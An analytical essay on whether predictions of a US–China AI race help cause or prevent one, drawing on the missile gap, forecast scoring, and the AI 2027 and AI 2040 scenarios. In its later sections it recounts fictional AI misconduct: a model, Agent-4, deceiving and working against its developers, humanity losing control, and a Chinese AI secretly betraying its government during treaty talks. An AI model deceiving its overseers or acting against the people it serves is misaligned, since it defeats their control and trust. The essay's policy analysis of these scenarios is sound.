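In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957 made this easy to believe. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that missiles were coming off the assembly line "like sausages", and American estimates of the Soviet missile force rose quickly.

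| Date | Source | Estimate of Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence | Able to have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962 |
| 1959 | Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist | 1,500 by 1963 |
| January 1960 | US Air Force | More than 800 by 1963 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence | No more than 25 |

The Soviet Union actually had four missiles during the scare, including prototypes. By 1961, satellite photographs showed 10 operational Soviet missiles, while the United States had 57.

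President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap long before then, because U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. He kept quiet to protect the flights, which were secret and violated Soviet airspace. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, and kept doing so after officials briefed him in July 1960. General Curtis LeMay still believed in the gap despite the lack of evidence, arguing that the missing missiles were in places the planes hadn't photographed. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no sign of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

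A false belief about a rival had shaped American politics for more than three years. According to President Lyndon Johnson, it also affected what the country built. He said in 1967 that satellites had shown the earlier guesses to be far too high: "We were doing things we didn't need to do." A similar scare about Soviet bombers, a few years before this one, had contributed to an American fleet of more than 2,500 bombers.

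It is much less clear that the belief made the Soviet Union race. The Soviets decided against building many of their first ICBMs, which took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch and which American satellites could find, so the predictions of hundreds of missiles by the early 1960s were wrong. They did build a large missile force later in the 1960s, but by then they had better missiles and had been through the Cuban missile crisis, so American alarm about a gap may not have been the cause. The case is good evidence for the first three steps of the mechanism and weak evidence for the last two.

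### Has it happened with AI?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world by 2030, according to Transformer. If talk of a race could quickly provoke a Chinese race to superintelligence, there should be signs of one by now. But China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project. The Wire China found no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

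Predictions of a race more plausibly affected China indirectly, through American policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer attributes this partly to the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. China later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used to make chips, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect".

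But the fund was China's third round of state investment in chips in a decade, and any country that lost access to foreign chips would have reason to make its own, even if no one had talked about a race. The timing also makes the role of AGI uncertain. Transformer reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls.

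Rhetoric may have affected Chinese debates about safety more directly. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to weaken Chinese caution without changing China's official goals.

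The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Scale AI and Palantir called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won defence contracts. Their warnings may have contributed to the increase, but the armed forces might have wanted the technology anyway. The increase is also tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres, and the hope of profit is enough to explain that spending.

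People sometimes cite a race to justify a decision already made. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the model showed Trump had been right. The Biden administration had cited competition with China when it restricted chip exports, but Sacks cited it as a reason to let Chinese systems run on American chips. If officials can draw opposite policies from the same rivalry, their choice between them must depend on other beliefs or interests.

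Not everyone who hears a prediction believes it. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the idea of an arms race helps American AI companies win government support. That gives companies a motive to predict a race, but it doesn't show how much effect their predictions have.

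Arbel and Tokson, among many others, have warned that talk of a race can help to create one, as has an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026). This is a real possibility, but the evidence above doesn't separate the effect of rhetoric from the effects of commercial competition, China's actual progress and ordinary rivalry between states.

### How to find out

Researchers could begin by checking whether a prediction came before the decision it may have influenced. If a government agency received a new estimate of Chinese plans in March and doubled its AI budget in June, the estimate may have contributed to the increase, unless the agency had already settled the budget in January. Comparing the agency with a similar one that never received the estimate would help to rule out other causes.

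Internal documents could help show whether predictions of a race influence companies. Suppose the minutes of a meeting showed that executives cut a safety test from eight weeks to four after a briefing about China, although no American competitor had announced anything new. That would be much better evidence than a speech about China, because a company might give such a speech to win a contract or avoid a regulation.

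A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the forecast. Researchers would give officials the same facts about Chinese AI, but randomly choose half the officials to also read a prediction that China will race whatever the United States does. They would then ask everyone how much to spend and how much safety testing to require. A matching experiment in China could use American predictions to test whether officials there respond in a way that would help cause a race. Officials' survey answers might still differ from what they would do with a real budget.

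### Warnings that make themselves false

A prediction can also prompt people to prevent what it describes. Merton called this a suicidal prophecy. In March 1963 Kennedy, by then president, warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and by 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear weapon. Kennedy's warning may have helped, though many countries lacked the money or the motive to build a bomb.

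Several people who predict an AI race hope their warnings will help prevent it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the dangers of a race in order to avoid one, and some readers take *AI 2027* as a warning. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers described the pressure not to slow down and asked for tools that would make slowing down possible. Anthropic's delay in November is perhaps the best candidate for a case in which warnings worked, since it followed Amodei's public warnings and no accident had prompted it. But Anthropic also wanted to protect its model from theft. The claim that a warning prevented a race needs as much proof as the claim that rhetoric caused one.

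The wording of a prediction probably affects whether it encourages a race or helps to prevent one. Kennedy's included an "unless", which gave his listeners something to do. A forecast that China will race whatever the United States does gives American policymakers no reason to offer it a deal. They would have a good reason to work on verification if the forecast were instead that China will race unless it can verify American restraint.

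### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

People often grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true estimate, but only if the forecast can't affect the event.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a race is 30% if a famous forecaster publishes a forecast of 0%. Every 10 percentage points added to the published forecast raise that chance by 6 points.

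| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a race | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 75% forecast matches the chance of a race after the forecast is published. But the forecaster scores best by announcing that a race is certain, because the announcement makes a race much more likely and the outcome therefore easier to predict. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster understood the situation before the forecast was published.

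A warning that makes a race less likely can worsen the forecaster's score for accuracy. If the chance of a race is 80% without a warning, and publishing that figure lowers it to 32%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.45, where lower is better. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25.

Forecasters can reduce both problems by attaching conditions. One might predict a 70% chance of a race if neither government can see what the other is doing, and 30% if each admits inspectors. Judges would score only the forecast whose condition was met. This helps when the forecast affects events mainly by changing whether governments admit inspectors, but a forecast could still affect what governments do once the inspectors are in. The two figures also don't prove that inspections prevent races, since governments that admit inspectors may already be less inclined to race.

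### Should forecasters keep quiet?

If a prediction could help to start a dangerous race, that is some reason not to publish it. The reason is strongest when the evidence is weak and the audience is large. An intelligence chief could do a lot of damage by announcing a hunch about a secret Chinese project, far more than a little-read blogger could.

A general rule of silence, though, would prevent useful warnings and leave the subject to people with something to gain. Eisenhower's silence about the U-2 photographs may have been necessary to protect the flights, but it left Kennedy and Alsop free to keep talking about a missile gap that the government had good reason to doubt. If forecasters instead shade their numbers to calm people, readers who find out will have no reason to trust the next forecast.

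A duty to state a prediction's conditions is more reasonable. Someone who predicts that China will race should say whether they mean its companies or its government, what the evidence is, and whether the prediction would change if the United States slowed down. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, they should correct it as publicly as they made it.

People who repeat a forecast often leave out its conditions. The American intelligence estimate of August 1958 concerned how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how many it would build, but people arguing publicly about the missile gap largely ignored the difference. Forecasters can't stop others from quoting them selectively, but they can put the condition in the same sentence as the number.

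## How do authors keep forecasts and recommendations apart?

Authors who worry that readers will mistake a forecast for advice can say which they are offering. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan borrowed, has published one of each. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. They call it "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. In July 2026, the group published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a story about how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this one "a recommendation, not a prediction".

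*AI 2027*, labeled a forecast, contains a little advice, and *AI 2040*, labeled a recommendation, contains many predictions, including the crucial one that China would agree to a deal.

### Two endings and one race

In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, hoping to beat its American competitors and a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. China's leader commits to the race in mid-2026, and Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By August the White House thinks it will lose catastrophically to China unless it keeps going. China is behind and would like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats don't take up its overtures.

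The story splits in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In one ending the company carries on and humanity loses control of its AI. In the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* contains less restraint than its name suggests. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a safer but weaker model, so it loses its lead by December. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the other to comply, so they do nothing. In February 2028 the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The two countries make peace that summer because their AI systems negotiate a treaty, in which the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government.

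Both endings therefore predict that the American and Chinese governments will race. They differ in whether one American company stops long enough to replace a dangerous model.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also used different methods to write the two endings. They based the race ending on what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore not a forecast of what would follow a vote to slow down, and a reader who takes it for one will be too optimistic. The authors reject many of the choices in both endings, but their statement that slowing down was better than racing is a recommendation.

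### What changes in Plan A

*AI 2040* starts from similar expectations, with superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless both governments act decisively. Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and wrote parts of the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in it America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves "naturally" and thwarts America when it has reason to. The scenario recommends what America should do and predicts how other countries would respond.

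In the story, an American president proposes joint regulation to China at the end of the 2020s. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training models below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause with systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. Thomas Larsen, one of the group, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

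The earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, describes the danger that Plan A is meant to avert and gives part of the reason to think China would cooperate. In that scenario, China wants a treaty because it is losing, and American officials aren't interested. If that is right, a change in American policy might be enough to produce a deal. Alexander also expects China to agree because it is losing, and adds that it shares many American fears about AI. But in the scenario, the talks of December 2027 fail even though China wants a slowdown, because neither side trusts the inspections. Plan A addresses this by having better monitoring technology ready, which Alexander says would take a year or two.

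The forecast alone doesn't justify Plan A. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the alternatives the group sketches: sabotaging China's projects (Plan B), using some of the American lead to work on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D), and halting indefinitely (Plan S). Choosing among the plans also requires premises about how many chips a country could hide, how long alignment research will take, and what else might go wrong during a long delay.

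Less than three weeks after the plan came out, Kokotajlo changed his advice about the first step. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argued, in line with ChinaTalk's estimates, that slowing the United States would slow China too. This claim about how a rival would respond makes the first step much less dependent on China's consent.

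### Advice that its authors don't expect anyone to take

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15%, and a group estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining the 48% estimate with the 5–20% range gives about a 3–10% chance that governments adopt a deal and keep it in good order for a decade.

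Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy needs. A commenter on the group's announcement made a similar point. The plan requires American politicians to believe by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy must reflect it, and the commenter doubted that politicians think this way.

Advice can be good even if people probably won't follow it. A doctor may tell smokers to quit while expecting that most won't. It matters more whether a failed attempt would leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo accepts that it could, because developers who resumed racing after several years might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. But it also requires companies to publish nearly everything about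 how they train their models, and governments couldn't destroy that knowledge afterwards.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, separates reasons to expect that the plan would fail by its authors' own standards from objections that it would destroy things the reviewer cares about. Better evidence about inspections or Chinese policy could settle some of the first kind of objection, but not the second.

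### Checking the race predictions

*AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions, so readers can check some of them.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | The leading American company concentrates on automating AI research, to beat China and its American rivals | In July 2026, employees of leading companies warned that automation of this research might be close |
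| Mid-2026 | China's best developers are about six months behind | ChinaTalk estimates six or seven months |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research and puts almost half its AI computing power behind one group | No public sign |
| February 2027 | China steals an American model, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks | Not yet due |
| August 2027 | Chinese overtures about a treaty lead nowhere | Not yet due, though the two governments agreed in May 2026 to start talks |

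The first two predictions did well, but neither establishes a race in the strict sense.

The third is the scenario's clearest prediction that a government will race. In it, China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, gives in to hawks in his party. The state builds a vast data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips. Over the following year, the best researchers join one group led by DeepCent.

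A building project and a merger on that scale would be hard to hide, so the lack of public signs of either suggests that China did not change course when *AI 2027* predicted it would.

A defender of the scenario could reply that all its events are running late. The group itself estimates that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the 15 months from publication to mid-2026 become 23, and China's change of course isn't due until about March 2027. This is partly reasonable, because China's leader in the scenario is reacting to progress in AI, but it assumes that politics slows at the same rate as technology. Anyone who makes this defence should also move the other dates, which would put the theft in early 2028, and should do so before the events happen.

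The scenario also failed to predict some of the companies' restraint. OpenBrain's leaders first seriously consider stopping in September 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training in 2026. A story that covers whole months in a few paragraphs might reasonably leave out an 11-day pause. Still, someone who relied on it would have expected the leading companies to keep going until much later.

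### What the group's grading measures

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put AI progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, based on the scenario's quantitative predictions. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

The figure depends somewhat on the method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the main ways of combining categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors thought this was a worse guide. If the 65% rate continued, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected it to take longer than that, because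 growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

One especially weak measure was the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate had been too high and said it wished it had better ones. Its scenario came out before a METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

None of this tests whether China would join the race, since the grading covered only 2025. Repeating the grading later wouldn't test it either, because it measures AI progress and not Chinese policy. By late 2026, Beijing could have merged its AI companies and seized their chips, or left them alone. If test scores and company revenues were the same either way, *AI 2027* would get the same score, although it would be right about China in only one case.

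Related surveys have the same limit. The AI Futures Project advertised a survey for 2026 that asked for predictions about test scores, revenues, AI's effect on the speed of research, and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an earlier survey and says it tracks something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities. Someone could hold that view and still think that China won't race.

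Grading the race predictions would require other measures, such as the share of China's AI chips under central control or the time that companies spend testing a model when a rival is ahead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) offers a good format. It grades eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. The scorecard describes this error as important to Aschenbrenner's geopolitical argument, and it is, because a country can't easily keep a lead in something that anyone can download.

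### A report that may not recommend

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, by design. Its job is to summarise the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated experts to advise the writers.

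The 2025 edition warns that competitive pressure may lead companies to put less time and money into managing risks, and that governments may do less about risks if they fear falling behind other countries. Both claims are descriptive, and the first closely matches racing in the strict sense. The report doesn't say whether governments should speed up, pause or negotiate.

The mandate makes this restraint easier to maintain. A reviewer could ask to remove a sentence recommending a pause because it falls outside the mandate, without having to argue about pauses. Countries with opposing policies can also accept a shared summary of the evidence even if they would never agree on a plan. The separation applies only to the document, and its contributors can take positions elsewhere. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the *AI 2027* website quotes his praise.

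Judgment can still enter through the choice of topics. A report on safety will usually describe competition as an obstacle to managing risk. It is less likely to discuss at length how competition lowers prices, or why a country might feel safer with a lead. Someone who read only this report might therefore end up more in favour of slowing down, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is strong may impose measures that turn out to be useless, and governments that wait may be unprepared for serious harm. This description is fair, but it makes a modest value judgment by treating both mistakes as serious. The report leaves governments to decide which mistake would be worse, and their answer often determines the policy.

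### Do disclaimers work?

Readers may take a scenario as advice even when its authors say it isn't. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. An official who already wanted to race could find support in its story of China stealing American models and staying two months behind, while one who feared losing control of AI could point to the ending in which racing destroys humanity.

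Readers can miss even simple qualifications. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because it was their most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note near the top of the page to clear up misunderstandings about the date. If readers overlooked the uncertainty about the date, many probably also overlooked the sentence about recommendations.

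Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors can fairly say that they aren't responsible for every use of their work. In a footnote, they deny mixing prediction and recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and say they hope that what they depict doesn't happen. Because of this disclaimer, a careful reader at least knows to judge the work as a forecast. A critic can then show that it was wrong about China, and they can't reply that they were only describing what people ought to do.

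Another objection is that choosing which futures to depict is a value judgment. Both endings of *AI 2027* lead to superintelligence by 2028. CFG's *Advanced AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes one in which AI reaches a plateau and is used for useful but narrow tasks. A government that planned for that future would worry less about a decisive Chinese lead and more about getting businesses to use the AI they already have.

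Authors can't depict every future, and likelihood is one defensible reason for choosing which to depict. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Progress in 2026 has also looked more like their scenario than like a plateau. But authors also choose futures because the stakes are high, which requires a value judgment. An author who describes a 10% chance of extinction before a 40% chance of slow economic growth is judging which matters more to the reader, even if the extinction estimate is accurate.

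So the objection shows that scenarios are selective, but not that their predictions are disguised advice. Authors could reduce the problem by giving rough probabilities for the futures they left out. This would also help readers who underestimate how quickly uncertainty builds up in a long story. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

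### Five questions for a race argument

Readers don't have to rely on an author's label. They can put the same questions to any argument that moves from a race to a policy:

1. Who is racing, or will race?
2. By when?
3. What measurement would show it?
4. Under what conditions does the prediction hold?
5. Which linking premise turns the prediction into advice?

The last question applies to research as well as rhetoric. Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, move from their experiment to advice about competitive pressure.

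*AI 2027* describes a dispute in September 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. The counterargument in the story is that a unilateral pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future". Politicians and executives make similar arguments in real life. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that people will argue this way, but they think slowing down is the better choice.

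The rival is DeepCent, which is backed by the Chinese state. The argument gives no date for when China would take the lead, but the story allows a rough estimate. DeepCent is two months behind and, in August, is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace. If the gap means two months of OpenBrain's progress, DeepCent would need about four months to reach the point where OpenBrain stopped, so a six-week pause would not give China the lead.

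It is also unclear what would count as a lead. The scenario usually measures a lead by how much each side's AI speeds up research, but "control over the future" suggests military or political dominance, which is much harder to measure. The prediction also depends on OpenBrain pausing alone, DeepCent not slowing down in response, and the American government doing nothing to help OpenBrain recover, none of which the passage mentions.

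The last of these conditions does not hold in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain loses its lead by December 2027, partly because it has gone back to a weaker model. But the president transfers most of its American competitors' computing power to it, and by February it is slightly ahead again. The recovery may be optimistic, since the authors designed that ending to turn out well, but it still shows that a developer can regain a lost lead.

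The advice not to pause follows from this prediction only if carrying on would keep control in American hands. The safety team's evidence suggests that Agent-4 is deceiving the company, so OpenBrain could stay ahead of China and still lose control to its own model, as it does in the other ending.
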